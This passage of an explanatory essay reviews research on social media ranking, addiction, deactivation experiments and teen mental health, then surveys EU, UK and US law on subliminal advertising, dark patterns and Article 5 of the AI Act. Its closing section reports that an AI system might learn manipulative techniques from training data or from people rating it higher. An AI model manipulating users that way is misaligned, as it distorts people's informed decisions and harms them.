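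The outcome each study measured matters at least as much. Ranking can transform a feed's content immediately, so an audit of one day's tweets finds clear differences. Attitudes change much less. In the experiment with X's algorithm, opinions about current events shifted but party loyalty did not, probably because people form opinions about a new investigation more easily than they change parties. The shifts in the two reranking experiments were also small and close to the limit of what the researchers could detect. For people shown fewer hostile posts, the plausible range for the shift was 0.15 to 4.06 degrees.

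Short and long experiments can detect different effects of ranking. Hostile posts raised people's anger by about 5 points out of 100 while they were using X, and removing them lowered it by about the same amount. Piccardi and colleagues found no such difference in emotions when they surveyed people after the experiment. Some effects of ranking therefore fade within days, while others, such as following new accounts, take weeks to build up. A six-month test can detect the slower ones, but the browser extensions did not work on phones, where people do most of their scrolling.

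The effect on time spent also differed between the platforms. The alternative rankings reduced use of Facebook, as one would expect if the company had already tuned its feed to keep people using it. On X they increased use by an average of 19 seconds a day, so X's ranking apparently did not maximise the engagement that critics accuse it of pursuing.

People's behaviour gives little sign that they would miss the hostile posts. If users valued them, taking away nine-tenths of them should have reduced the time people spent on X. Piccardi and colleagues detected no reduction, though their study could have missed a small one. They also found that hostile political posts got no more engagement than other political posts, although political posts in general got more than the rest. So a company could probably show fewer hostile posts without losing much of its users' time or engagement.

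However, rankings designed to improve people's feeds can also show them what they would not choose. On average, users of the five alternative rankings reported slightly worse experiences on social media, by 0.038 standard deviations. The ranking that added news reduced polarisation the most (0.044) but also worsened people's experience the most (0.068). The ranking that promoted constructive posts and moved down outrage reduced polarisation almost as much (0.042) without clearly worsening people's experience.

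### Should people's answers count for more?

The obvious remedy, which some regulators favour, is to ask people what they want and rank by their answers. Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, studied people aged 18 to 24 who said they wanted high-quality news but often engaged with posts from unreliable sources. Of the 38 eligible people in their survey, 34 showed a gap between stated and revealed preferences, which suggests gaps are common, though the sample is tiny. The interviews can't add evidence about how common gaps are, because the researchers left out the four people without one and analysed interviews with 20 of the rest.

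In the interviews, participants assembled a news feed for an invented person. They included more reliable sources than a feed designed for engagement did, and found the result more satisfying. They also kept some posts for being entertaining or relevant. Choosing for somebody else removes the temptation to click, which helps bring out a considered view. But it also removes the boredom of reading the result, and people readily recommend to others what they would not read themselves.

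Milli and colleagues came closer to a real test. From the roughly twenty tweets that each person had rated, they picked the ten the person most wanted to see. These tweets were less angry and less partisan than the ones Twitter's ranking had put first, and they made readers happier. So far, the tweets people choose on reflection seem better than those the ranking chooses for them.

But the reduction in partisanship came almost entirely from dropping tweets by the other side. The new selection had less hostility towards the reader's own party and about as much as before towards its opponents. People may still want to see their opponents insulted when they think about what they want, which would count against the view that hostile politics appeals only to impulse. Earlier research on Facebook found the opposite for race and religion, where ranking by stated preference showed people less of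 their own group. People may therefore be more tolerant, on reflection, about some subjects than others.

Readers could choose from only about twenty tweets, half of which Twitter had picked for engagement, so polite tweets from the other side may have been too rare for anyone to ask for. When Milli and colleagues broke ties between equally wanted tweets by preferring those without hostility to opponents, they greatly reduced the hostility without giving people more tweets from their own side. However, readers had not asked for this tie-break, which is a judgement about what is good for society.

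Asking people is a better way to find out whether they were glad to see a post than measuring how long they paused on it. Their answers are less reliable about why they chose it, since the Reddit readers hardly ever mentioned a post's position, even though it had influenced them. People may also give answers that sound respectable, and a platform can ask about only a tiny fraction of what it shows. It can record behaviour for every post, but behaviour mixes what people value with what tempted them and what happened to be at the top.

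X's two feeds offer a rough check, because in 2023 users had to deliberately choose the chronological one. Most hadn't, which is weak evidence that they preferred the algorithmic feed, since many people never change a default. The people who had opted out are more informative. When Gauthier and colleagues switched some of them to the algorithmic feed, those users spent more time on X than the ones who kept the chronological feed. The two-selves model predicts this if the algorithmic feed is more moreish. It also predicts that they would be worse off, but the researchers found no clear effect on well-being. A general question about life satisfaction may be too blunt to detect the effect of a change in one app.

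Helping people do what they would choose on reflection can also backfire if the recommender keeps learning from their behaviour. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a short-video platform that boosted clips of celebrities telling people to go to bed, between 1 and 5 a.m., for a randomly chosen group of users. During the campaign week, those users' late-night use rose by 14.75 percent and their total use by 2.18 percent, and use stayed higher for weeks after the clips stopped.

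Luo and colleagues argue that the platform had been underestimating how much some users liked celebrities, and that the clips helped correct this by giving those users something to respond to. The recommender used the responses to show them more videos of the same kind. The two-selves model also predicts more viewing, but on that model the recommender could equally have found videos that those users found hard to stop watching, even when they should have stopped.

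In the model, the reflective self decides whether to open the app, so return visits should be a better measure of a feed's value than the length of each visit. Some researchers have designed recommenders around this idea, and others have proposed counting passive behaviour only where it agrees with what people say they want. Companies already track return visits, so they could give them more weight without surveying users. However, someone who opens an app out of habit may not have decided to, in which case the return visit isn't good evidence of the feed's value.

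## Is heavy use a compulsion, and does it do harm?

Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026), in *Digital addiction*, define addiction as a habit combined with a self-control problem, so someone who opens an app out of habit isn't necessarily addicted to it. A habit forms when using something now increases the desire for it later. People have a self-control problem if they intend to use less of something in future and then fail to do so. Cigarettes involve both, since each one a smoker fails to resist strengthens the later craving. A daily run can be a habit without any self-control problem.

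That is how economists use the word. Psychiatrists define it more strictly, as having difficulty controlling a behaviour and continuing it despite harmful consequences. The American diagnostic manual, DSM-5, lists gambling disorder as a behavioural addiction, and the World Health Organization's ICD-11 includes gaming disorder. Neither includes social media addiction, and King, Maurage and colleagues describe other online behaviours as only possible candidates for inclusion. Somebody who watches videos for half an hour longer than planned every night could be addicted by the economists' definition without having a disorder that a psychiatrist would diagnose.

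### Likes and slot machines

The best-known explanation for compulsive use compares a phone to a slot machine. In the mid-20th century the psychologist B. F. Skinner put rats and pigeons in boxes where pressing a lever or pecking a disc could produce food. When the food came after an unpredictable number of responses, the animals responded fast and steadily, and kept going long after the food stopped. Slot machines pay out just as unpredictably, and some gamblers can't stop playing them. Likes, messages and interesting posts also arrive unpredictably, so by this argument people will keep posting, scrolling and checking even when they get little for it.

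Persistence of this kind doesn't require a compulsion. If every press has brought food so far, a single empty press suggests that something has changed. If each press has a one in ten chance of bringing food, 20 presses in a row will all be empty about 12 percent of the time (0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12), so a rat that keeps pressing may not yet be able to tell that the food has stopped.

Lindström, Bellander and colleagues (2021), in *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement*, tested whether people respond to likes as animals respond to food. They used more than a million posts by 4,168 people on Instagram and on three forums about men's fashion, women's fashion and gardening. In their model, people choose how long to wait before posting again. Posting again quickly takes more effort, but waiting delays the next likes. In a simplified version, waiting for a time τ has a total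 cost of

C/τ + Rτ

where C is how much the person minds the effort and R is the average rate of likes. The cost is lowest when τ = √(C/R), so people who get likes at a higher rate should post sooner.

On Instagram, people waited about 18 percent less time, or eight hours less, before posting again when their recent rate of likes was high than when it was low. On the three forums, the reductions were 8, 16 and 18 percent. The model described about 70 percent of the Instagram users better than one in which likes made no difference. To test whether likes caused the change, Lindström and colleagues had 176 people post memes for 25 minutes and gave them likes from invented users. People took about 11 percent longer between posts when each post earned 0 to 9 likes than when it earned 10 to 19.

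So people post more often when their posts get more likes, but responding to rewards doesn't by itself show compulsion. The slot machine comparison depends on unpredictable rewards, and the experiment didn't vary unpredictability, because in both conditions the number of likes was drawn at random from a range of ten. A direct test would give one group exactly ten likes per post and another group a random number from 0 to 20, then stop the likes and see which group kept posting longer. The study also covers only posting, whereas critics of feeds worry mostly about viewing.

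Brain scans show that likes activate many of the same brain areas as food and money, but this is weak evidence of addiction, since people can enjoy a meal or a pay rise without being addicted to either. Popular accounts often say that each like delivers a "hit" of dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain that helps animals learn from rewards. The theory behind Lindström's model holds that the background level of dopamine tracks the average rate of reward, and in one earlier study a drug that raised dopamine made people respond faster. But Lindström and colleagues measured only posts, and they say their data can't settle the biology or whether heavy use is addictive.

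### Paying people to use their phones less

In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) measured habits and self-control problems separately in a 2020 experiment with about 2,000 American adults. Participants installed an app that recorded their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

One randomly chosen group received a bonus of $2.50 for every hour they cut from their app use over three weeks. Their use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39 percent. They still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than people without the bonus in the three weeks after the payments stopped, and 12 minutes less in the three weeks after that. If habit played no part, their use should have returned to normal as soon as the payments ended.

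Another random group could set daily time limits on their own apps. Changes to a limit took effect the next day, and most people could not immediately override a limit once they reached it. Setting limits was optional and unpaid, yet 78 percent set limits that constrained their use and kept them until the final weeks. Use in this group fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16 percent. On average, people would give up $4.20 to keep the limits for three weeks, which they would have little reason to do if they had no self-control problem.

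Allcott, Gentzkow and Song combined the two results in a model, which implies that participants would have used these apps 48 minutes (31 percent) less per day without self-control problems. This is more than twice the 22 minutes that the limits cut, because in the model using an app less today also weakens tomorrow's habit.

A rough calculation gives a similar answer. After the bonus, the saving fell from 19 minutes to 12, so each three-week period kept about 63 percent of the saving from the one before. If that continued, the later savings would add up to

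19 / (1 − 0.63) ≈ 51 minutes

for an original cut of 56. Each minute cut now would therefore save about another 0.9 of a minute later, and a permanent cut of 22 minutes would grow to about 22 × 1.9 ≈ 42.

However, the effect of the limits declined slightly over the 12 weeks, perhaps because people lost some motivation. It should have grown if habits had weakened in this way. Unlike the measured 22 minutes, the 48 is a projection that assumes, for example, that habits fade at a constant rate and that the limits removed self-control problems completely. If the limits removed only some of these problems, the true figure would be higher. On the other hand, the researchers guided people through choosing limits, and they expect that just offering the feature would have had a smaller effect. The total includes web browsers, so "31 percent of social media use" is a loose description.

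According to the model, self-control problems added less than 10 minutes a day for 22 percent of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13 percent. In the initial survey, about 42 percent did not want to change how much they used their phones, while about 40 percent wanted to cut their use by more than a fifth.

Questionnaires about addiction give much more alarming figures. In the same sample, 84 percent often or always had at least one sign of moderate addiction. But the signs included checking the phone immediately on waking, which anyone who uses it as an alarm clock will do.

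People can also overuse something and still be better off with it. Allcott and colleagues put the total cost of this overuse to American users at about $20 billion a year. They cite estimates that a single platform is worth between $50 billion and more than $300 billion a year to its American users. Researchers usually get such estimates by asking people how much they would have to be paid to give up a platform while everyone else keeps it.

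### Users who would pay for everyone to leave

Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, surveyed more than 1,000 American college students. They first offered TikTok and Instagram users money to deactivate their accounts for four weeks while everybody else stayed on. They then asked about a plan in which all participating students at the same university would deactivate together. The researchers said they would carry out the plan if they could recruit two-thirds of the university's students, so the answers could have real consequences.

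| Average answer from users, for four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment wanted to leave alone | $55 | $47 |
| Payment wanted to leave if the other participants are also asked to leave | $39 | $37 |
| Amount they would pay for all participants, themselves included, to leave | $24 | $6 |
| Share who would pay something for all to leave | 60% | 46% |

The average TikTok user therefore wanted $55 to give up an app they would have paid $24 to abolish on campus. These figures are consistent if being the only one without TikTok is worse than a campus where nobody has it. Compared with that campus, the average user is $24 worse off using TikTok. Leaving alone would make them another $55 worse off, for a total of $79.

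Students most often said they still used TikTok because they feared missing out. Students, including those who did not use it, would have paid an average of $43 for everyone to leave the platform, according to The Hamilton Project's *Product market traps in social media* (2026).

Some students may have doubted that the mass deactivation would happen. For Instagram, students put the chance at about 45 percent on average. But those who thought it more likely gave more negative values, so doubt probably didn't produce the result. Students also valued map apps highly when asked the same questions, so the method doesn't produce negative values for everything. A bigger weakness is that only 57 percent of those who started the TikTok survey and 46 percent of those who started the Instagram survey agreed to take part in the deactivation study. People willing to leave for four weeks may like the platforms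 less than other users do.

The result weakens the economists' argument that continued viewing is evidence that people benefit from feeds, but it doesn't show that anyone is addicted. A student with perfect self-control would still stay on TikTok if leaving meant losing touch with classmates. A time limit would do little to help that student, who needs the classmates to leave too.

### What happens when people stop

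If heavy use makes people unhappy, they should feel better after giving it up. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiment on this question, with 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. It was part of the academics' project with Meta before the 2020 election. The researchers offered 27 percent of the users $150 to stay off the platform for six weeks, and offered the rest $25 to stay off for only the first week. After the election, they asked everyone how often they had felt happy, depressed or anxious in the previous four weeks.

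People who left Facebook for the full six weeks scored 0.060 standard deviations better on mood than the others, and people who left Instagram scored 0.041 better. An improvement of 0.06 would move someone from the median to just above 52 percent of people. The libertarian magazine Reason (2025) pointed out that the Instagram result is not statistically significant after a correction for testing many outcomes. The correction covers 61 outcomes, many of them political, so a reader interested only in mood could reasonably give it less weight, though the Instagram effect would still be tiny.

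Other experiments by members of the same team found effects of similar size.

| Change in use | Length | Improvement in well-being (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Bonus for using six apps less | 3 weeks | 0.09 |
| Self-imposed time limits | 6 weeks | 0.04, not clearly different from zero |
| Off Facebook, earlier experiment | 4 weeks | 0.09 |
| Off Facebook, 2020 election | 5 weeks more than the comparison group | 0.06 |
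| Off Instagram, 2020 election | 5 weeks more than the comparison group | 0.04, unclear after correction |

For comparison, psychological interventions such as therapy and training improve people's emotional state by an average of 0.27. In the bonus experiment, people mainly reported concentrating better and being less distracted, and showed no clear change in happiness, anxiety or depression.

These small averages are compatible with serious harm to a minority. If one person in ten improved by 0.6 and nobody else changed, the average would be 0.06. In the 2020 experiment, people also moved most of the time they saved from Facebook, and all the time they saved from Instagram, to other apps, so the experiment compared platforms with each other more than it compared phones with life offline. But the effects could be smaller than they look. Participants knew they were in an experiment, which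 may have influenced their answers, and an extra $125 may have improved some participants' moods.

In a 2024 meta-analysis of 27 smaller experiments, the psychologist Christopher Ferguson found a similarly small average effect of about 0.09, which he could not distinguish from zero. The social psychologist Jonathan Haidt and his colleague Zach Rausch objected that Ferguson had mixed very short experiments, in which people may miss their apps and feel worse, with longer ones in which stopping seemed to help. Length could well matter, but the deactivations in the table lasted for weeks and still had small effects.

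Correlational studies are far more common than experiments. A 2022 meta-analysis of 226 of them by Jeffrey Hancock and colleagues found that social media use was weakly associated with depression and anxiety, but also with better social well-being. Such correlations are a poor guide to cause. When Allcott and colleagues applied the usual correlational methods to their own participants, the estimates differed from the experimental result in unpredictable directions.

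### The dispute over adolescents

The large deactivation experiments included only adults, while the public argument is mostly about teenagers. Wiesböck, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ADDICT*, cite a World Health Organization figure that 11 percent of adolescents in its European region report problematic use of social media. Young people's mental health has also got worse, with one index of their emotional state falling by 0.37 standard deviations between 2008 and 2022.

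Haidt blames much of this decline on smartphones and social media. He argues that depression and anxiety rose among teenagers in several countries in the early 2010s, just as they moved their social lives onto phones, and that the rise was steepest among girls, who use social media most. The psychologist Candice Odgers replies that this evidence is mostly correlational, and that teenagers who already have mental health problems may use the platforms more, or differently.

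The correlations are also weak. In 2019 Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski analysed surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents and found that digital technology use accounted for at most 0.4 percent of the variation in well-being, a correlation of about 0.06 (√0.004). Haidt and others answered that this analysis combined social media with television, and girls with boys, and that the link is stronger for girls on social media. Their criticism of the average is fair, but a stronger correlation among girls wouldn't show which causes which.

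One result from the deactivation experiment fits Haidt's account. Women aged 18 to 24 who left Instagram improved by 0.111 standard deviations, more than other groups did, Business Today (2026) reports. If leaving Instagram did as much for teenage girls, the effect would equal 30 percent of the 0.37 decline, though the two figures come from different indexes. But the researchers had not planned this comparison between groups, and splitting a large sample into many groups usually produces a few striking differences by chance.

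Haidt's best argument is that these experiments test what happens when one person quits, which would understate the harm if phones have changed how a whole year group spends its time. A teenager who quits alone would not get the old social life back, and might be lonelier for quitting. The college students who would pay for everyone to leave TikTok, but not to leave by themselves, seem to have thought the same.

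To test this, researchers need cases where a whole group gains or loses access at once. Braghieri, Levy and Makarin studied Facebook's arrival at American colleges in 2004 and 2005 and found that it worsened students' mental health. Facebook had no news feed then, so engagement ranking and infinite scroll cannot explain the effect, though students comparing themselves with one another might. School phone bans also affect everyone at once, and Allcott and colleagues cite several studies in which bans improved pupils' well-being, academic performance or both. But a ban removes every distraction on the phone, so these studies provide little evidence about social media in particular.

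These studies make a group effect plausible, but they don't show that it is large enough to explain most of the decline since 2008, as the claim of serious harm to a generation requires.

### Infinite scroll, autoplay and notifications

Critics call certain features "addictive design". Infinite scroll removes the bottom of the page, where a reader might have stopped. Autoplay starts the next video unless the viewer intervenes, and notifications bring people back after they have left. In February 2026 the European Commission said that TikTok's constant supply of new content could put people into "autopilot mode". TikTok called the findings "categorically false" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*).

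The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) reports that the Commission also said TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how often people open the app and how long minors use it at night. These are good measures of heavy use, and children may lose sleep by using the app at night. But the measures don't show whether a child tried to stop and couldn't, or which feature was responsible.

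There is little research on individual design features. King and colleagues call the study of how design affects people's control over their use "important but underdeveloped". Wiesböck and colleagues write that infinite scroll, autoplay and push notifications are "associated with" compulsive use, which would be true even if compulsive users simply encountered these features more often. *Addictive online design* (2026), a review by the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, says only that problematic use "might result" from such design, and it covers gaps and points of debate in the evidence.

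A few experiments have changed one feature at a time. Brennan Schaffner and colleagues asked 76 American Netflix users to turn off autoplay and found that they watched less per day and in shorter sessions. This is fairly direct evidence that autoplay prolongs viewing, at least on Netflix, but it doesn't show that the extra viewing was unwanted.

In 2019, Nicholas Fitz and colleagues tested different notification schedules on 237 smartphone users. People who received notifications in three predictable batches a day reported better moods and more control over their phones than people who received them as usual. This experiment is a closer test of whether unpredictable rewards are a problem than the study of likes, but batching also meant fewer interruptions, which could explain the benefit. People who received no notifications were more anxious and more afraid of missing something, so removing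 a feature can be worse than changing it.

The main argument against infinite scroll is still that it removes a natural stopping point. That is plausible, and the Netflix result supports it indirectly. But without infinite scroll, people might just tap "next page" as often as they now swipe.

The technology think tank ITIF (2026) concludes that "addictive design" is a "made-up category". Its head of European tech policy, Patrick Grady, says that social media addiction is not a recognised disorder and that no clinical evidence shows these design features cause addiction. He is right that the disorder isn't recognised, and the experiments on autoplay and notifications measured viewing and mood, not a clinical disorder. But people can have a real problem without a recognised diagnosis. Gaming disorder entered the ICD only in 2019, and some people presumably played compulsively before then. The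 people who paid for limits on their own phones also had a problem worth solving, whether or not a psychiatrist would call it an addiction.

Grady's objection to the definition is stronger. If a feature counts as addictive because it leads to "excessive" use, he argues, then books and television might count too. The DSA Observatory's *How Have Platforms Addressed Addictive Design Under DSA* also notes that the term lacks a precise definition. But *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026) points out that it now appears in two EU legislative proposals.

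Allcott and colleagues offer a definition that avoids this problem. A feature is addictive if people use it in the moment but, choosing in advance, would rather not have it. If it increases use and people would still choose to have it, it is merely engaging. Novels are engaging by this definition, since few readers would pay to have their reading time limited. A platform could test infinite scroll by letting a random group of users turn it off from the following day, then measuring how many do so and how much less they scroll. Evidence from time limits on whole apps already shows that many people want some restraint, but not which features they want to limit.

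## Laws on manipulative advertising and deceptive interfaces

Most laws on advertising and interfaces don't require proof that a design causes compulsion, which is hard to establish. Regulators usually have to prove something more concrete, such as a hidden message, a false claim or a charge the customer never agreed to.

### Messages people can't notice

Concern about subliminal advertising has persisted, even though James Vicary invented the popcorn experiment that caused alarm about it. The European Union's *Audiovisual Media Services Directive* (2010) still requires that advertisements on television and on-demand services "shall not use subliminal techniques". (A directive is an EU law that each member state must write into its own law.) The amended version also has rules for video-sharing platforms, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *Audiovisual commercial communications*.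 Britain's advertising regulator, the ASA, reprints the EU wording in an appendix to its broadcasting code.

A regulator only has to prove that an advertisement used such a technique, not that anybody bought anything. This makes the ban easy to apply, though later experiments suggest that the technique poses a weak threat.

Britain's Communications Act 2003 uses broader language, forbidding broadcasters from influencing people's minds "without their being aware, or fully aware, of what has occurred". The more natural reading is that viewers must be able to notice the message, whether or not they understand its effect on them. A very literal reading would cover much ordinary advertising, because few viewers are fully aware of why a face caught their eye.

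### False claims and pressure

The European Union's main law on selling to consumers is the *Unfair Commercial Practices Directive* (2005). Under its general test, a practice is unfair if it falls below the standard of care expected of honest traders and is likely to "materially distort" consumers' behaviour. That means impairing their ability to make an informed decision so much that they make a choice they would not otherwise have made.

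The directive describes two types of unfair practice in more detail. A misleading practice deceives people or leaves out information they need, and even a factually correct advertisement can mislead through its presentation. An aggressive practice uses harassment, coercion or "undue influence", which means exploiting a position of power to pressure the consumer. In both cases the authority must also show that the practice is likely to affect the consumer's decision.

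The authority can skip that last step for practices on a blacklist. The original list had 31 entries, and later amendments added more. Several of the original entries involve biases that plausibly evolved. Traders may not exaggerate the danger to a family that doesn't buy the product, pose as fellow consumers, or tell a customer that the seller's job depends on the sale.

Another entry covers false deadlines, such as a timer on a shop's website that counts down to the end of a sale and restarts whenever it reaches zero. The authority has to show that the deadline was false and that the shop used it to hurry people. If the sale ends when the timer reaches zero, this entry does not prohibit the timer, although it hurries customers just as much.

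Authorities can stop an unfair practice without proving intent, negligence or actual loss, so they can act against a company that arrived at a misleading page by trial and error. They can also require a trader to produce evidence for factual claims, and treat the claims as inaccurate if the evidence is inadequate.

Britain kept equivalent rules after leaving the EU. Lewis Silkin's *European court considers cognitive bias when applying average consumer test* (2024) describes their move into the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024. Since April 2025 the Competition and Markets Authority has been able to fine companies up to 10 percent of their worldwide turnover for breaking the rules, without going to court first.

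### The average consumer

To decide whether a practice would change people's choices, courts imagine an "average consumer" who is reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect. The test doesn't require proof that a given percentage of customers fell for the practice. Judges decide how a typical person would react, which raises the question of whether a typical person has biases.

This question reached the EU's Court of Justice in an Italian case. The bank Compass Banca had asked people taking out loans to sign insurance contracts at the same time, some covering risks unrelated to the loan. The insurance was optional, but Italy's competition authority argued that presenting the two together made them look like a single offer, an example of the bias called framing. It wanted the bank to wait seven days between the two signatures. The bank thought this was disproportionate and offered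 other changes. The authority rejected them and fined the bank €4.7 million.

In November 2024 the court ruled that an average consumer's judgement can suffer from cognitive biases, but that an authority must still "duly establish" that the practice materially distorted behaviour in the particular circumstances. Hinrichs and De Hert (2025), in *Case C-646/22 Compass Banca*, call this a cautious update with a rather high threshold and expect courts in different countries to apply it differently.

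The threshold would be hard to meet for most of the appeals that critics describe. For example, one extra negative word in an Upworthy headline did not change what the typical reader did.

### Children and less healthy food

The directive gives more protection to groups that are especially susceptible to a practice because of age, infirmity or credulity, if the trader could have foreseen this. Courts judge the practice by its likely effect on an average member of that group. The blacklist also forbids advertisements that directly urge children to buy something or pester their parents for it. In 2013 Germany's Federal Court of Justice applied this rule to an advertisement for the online game *Runes of Magic*, which told players, in the informal German used with children, to grab a bargain on equipment.

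An advertisement can still show children a delighted child with a toy, as long as it doesn't tell them to buy the toy. *Towards an EU Consumer Law Fit for the Digital Age* (2026), by the Brussels regulation think tank CERRE, reports that the EU has no general rules protecting minors online, only sector-specific rules that overlap in places and miss some companies.

Since 5 January 2026, Britain has banned advertisements for less healthy food and drink on television between 5.30 a.m. and 9 p.m., and paid advertisements for them online at any time. A product counts as less healthy if it belongs to one of 13 categories, such as sweets or pizza, and scores too high on a nutrient test. The test adds points for energy, saturated fat, sugar and sodium, and subtracts points for fibre, protein, and fruit, vegetables and nuts. The regulator doesn't have to prove that the advertisement misled anyone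 or that a child ate more.

Companies with fewer than 250 employees are exempt, and so are brand advertisements that don't show an identifiable less healthy product. The second exemption could be large, because if food advertisements work by reminding children of eating, a burger chain's logo and jingle may have the same effect even when the advertisement doesn't show a burger.

The government expected the restrictions to remove up to 7.2 billion kilocalories a year from children's diets. Shared among roughly 14 million people under 18, this is

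7,200,000,000 / (14,000,000 × 365) ≈ 1.4

kilocalories per child per day. The effect may be larger for children who see the most advertisements, but the average is tiny next to the 60 kilocalories or so that children ate in experiments after seeing food advertising.

### Advertisements chosen with personal data

The EU's Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, limits how online platforms target advertisements. Article 28 forbids them to target advertisements by using personal data to profile a user when they are "aware with reasonable certainty" that the user is a minor. Article 26 forbids them to target advertisements at users of any age through profiling that uses sensitive data, such as data on health, religion, political opinions or sexual orientation.

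To enforce either article, a regulator must prove what data the platform used. Under Article 28, it must also prove what the platform knew about the user's age. The advertisement's content is irrelevant, and the regulator doesn't have to show that anyone was harmed. But platforms don't have to collect extra data to find out who is a minor, so a 12-year-old who claims to be 18 may get no protection.

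Personality isn't on the list of sensitive data. Targeting introverts by their Facebook Likes, as Matz's team did, would therefore be lawful under Article 26 unless the Likes also revealed a sensitive fact such as religion. In a 2022 case about officials' published declarations of interests, the Court of Justice ruled that data which indirectly reveals a sensitive fact also counts as sensitive.

These articles do little about biases that everybody shares, because advertisers can exploit those biases without profiling anyone. For example, a manufacturer of sweets already knows that children like sugar, and it can choose to advertise beside a cartoon based on the cartoon's content.

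### How well dark patterns work

A dark pattern is an interface design that steers people into choices they would not otherwise make. Counts of dark patterns depend heavily on the definition used. In 2020 Linda Di Geronimo and colleagues found that 95 percent of 240 popular apps contained at least one. But they counted any design that seemed to benefit the app instead of the user, which could include an ordinary advertisement in a free app.

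In *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, Luguri and Strahilevitz (2021) measured the effect of manipulative interface designs. They told nearly 2,000 American adults that they were now enrolled in an identity-theft protection plan with a monthly fee, and varied how hard it was to decline. When people could simply accept or decline, 11.3 percent kept the plan. In a second group, acceptance was marked as "recommended", and people who wanted to refuse had to click "Other options" and then give a reason; 25.8 percent kept the plan. A third group also had to wait through several pages about identity theft before they could refuse, and 41.9 percent kept it.

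Because Luguri and Strahilevitz assigned people at random, the results show how many made a choice they would not otherwise have made, which is just what European law asks. In the milder version, at least

(25.8 − 11.3) / 25.8 ≈ 56 percent

of those who kept the plan would have refused it on a plain screen. In the harsher version it was at least 73 percent. The plan did not exist, though, so nobody had the chance to notice a charge and cancel.

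Only the harsher version made people angry, which suggests that a company could use the milder one without losing many customers. Less educated people were also more susceptible to the milder version. A legal test based on the average consumer could miss a practice that works mainly on people with less education.

In a second experiment, Luguri and Strahilevitz tested the designs separately. Hiding information and asking confusing questions worked especially well, while raising the price of the plan made little difference. Messages urging people to act now did not increase sales. Designs that obscured the choice or made refusal laborious therefore did better than appeals to urgency, which is some support for laws that concentrate on deception and obstruction. The results also imply that false deadlines, which are on the European blacklist, may often fail.

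### Europe's rule on deceptive interfaces

Article 25 of the Digital Services Act forbids online platforms from designing their interfaces in a way that "deceives or manipulates" users or otherwise materially distorts or impairs their ability to make free and informed decisions, according to the text reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*. The regulator doesn't have to show that the decision concerned a purchase.

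The article has large gaps. It applies to social networks, marketplaces and other platforms that carry users' content, but not to a retailer's own website, and it exempts small companies. It also excludes any practice "covered by" the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive or the EU's data protection law, and nobody has settled what "covered" means.

If the practices "covered" by the directive include every commercial practice aimed at consumers, Article 25 applies mostly to people who aren't acting as consumers, such as a shopkeeper selling through a marketplace, who would then have a protection that the customers lack. If they include only the practices that the directive forbids, Article 25 can still prohibit a design that passes the directive's tests, but those tests are so broad that it is hard to think of a manipulative design that would pass them.

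In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million for several breaches of the Digital Services Act, one of which involved its blue checkmark. The checkmark once meant that Twitter had verified an account, but X sold it to anyone without checking their identity. The Commission found this deceptive under Article 25 of the Act, but did not discuss whether consumer law already covered it. The planned Digital Fairness Act may close some of the gaps in existing law.

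### Amazon Prime and American law

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against "unfair or deceptive" practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choice. It is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. A small loss to each of many people can count as substantial injury.

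The FTC was using these powers against dark patterns before the term was common. Built In's *How Much Can We Regulate Dark Patterns?* describes the FTC's case against the payday lender AMG, which used confusing wording and loans that renewed automatically. The courts agreed that AMG had been deceptive, but in 2021 the Supreme Court ruled that the part of the law the FTC had relied on did not let it recover the borrowers' money. A narrower law from 2010, the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act, does allow refunds and penalties. It requires companies selling subscriptions that renew automatically to disclose the terms before taking payment details, get the customer's informed consent, and provide a simple way to cancel.

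The FTC used both laws when it sued Amazon in June 2023 over Prime, the company's subscription for fast delivery and streaming. The agency alleged that Amazon had enrolled millions of people without their consent, partly by making it hard to find the option to buy something without joining. Members who wanted to cancel had to get through four pages, six clicks and fifteen options, in a process that Amazon employees called "Iliad" after Homer's long poem about the Trojan War.

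On 17 September 2025 a judge ruled that Amazon had broken the 2010 law by taking billing details before disclosing Prime's terms. The remaining issues went to trial, and within days Amazon settled for $2.5 billion without admitting wrongdoing. The settlement included a $1 billion civil penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds for an estimated 35 million customers, about $43 each. Amazon also agreed to provide a clear button for declining Prime and an easy way to cancel.

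Because the case settled, no court decided whether the "Iliad" process was unlawful. The FTC had to show what the pages disclosed, what customers had agreed to and how they could cancel. Amazon's own screens were evidence on all three, so the case didn't depend on any theory about human nature.

### Manipulative AI

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has forbidden certain kinds of manipulation since 2 February 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*. The European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* set out four conditions, all of which a regulator must prove:

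1. A company sells, supplies or uses an AI system.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. These have the aim or effect of materially distorting behaviour, by appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision.
4. The resulting behaviour causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

The ban applies even if nobody intends the manipulation. According to the guidelines, a system might learn manipulative techniques from its training data, or because people rate it more highly when it uses them. The ban therefore fits the critics' argument about optimisers well. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

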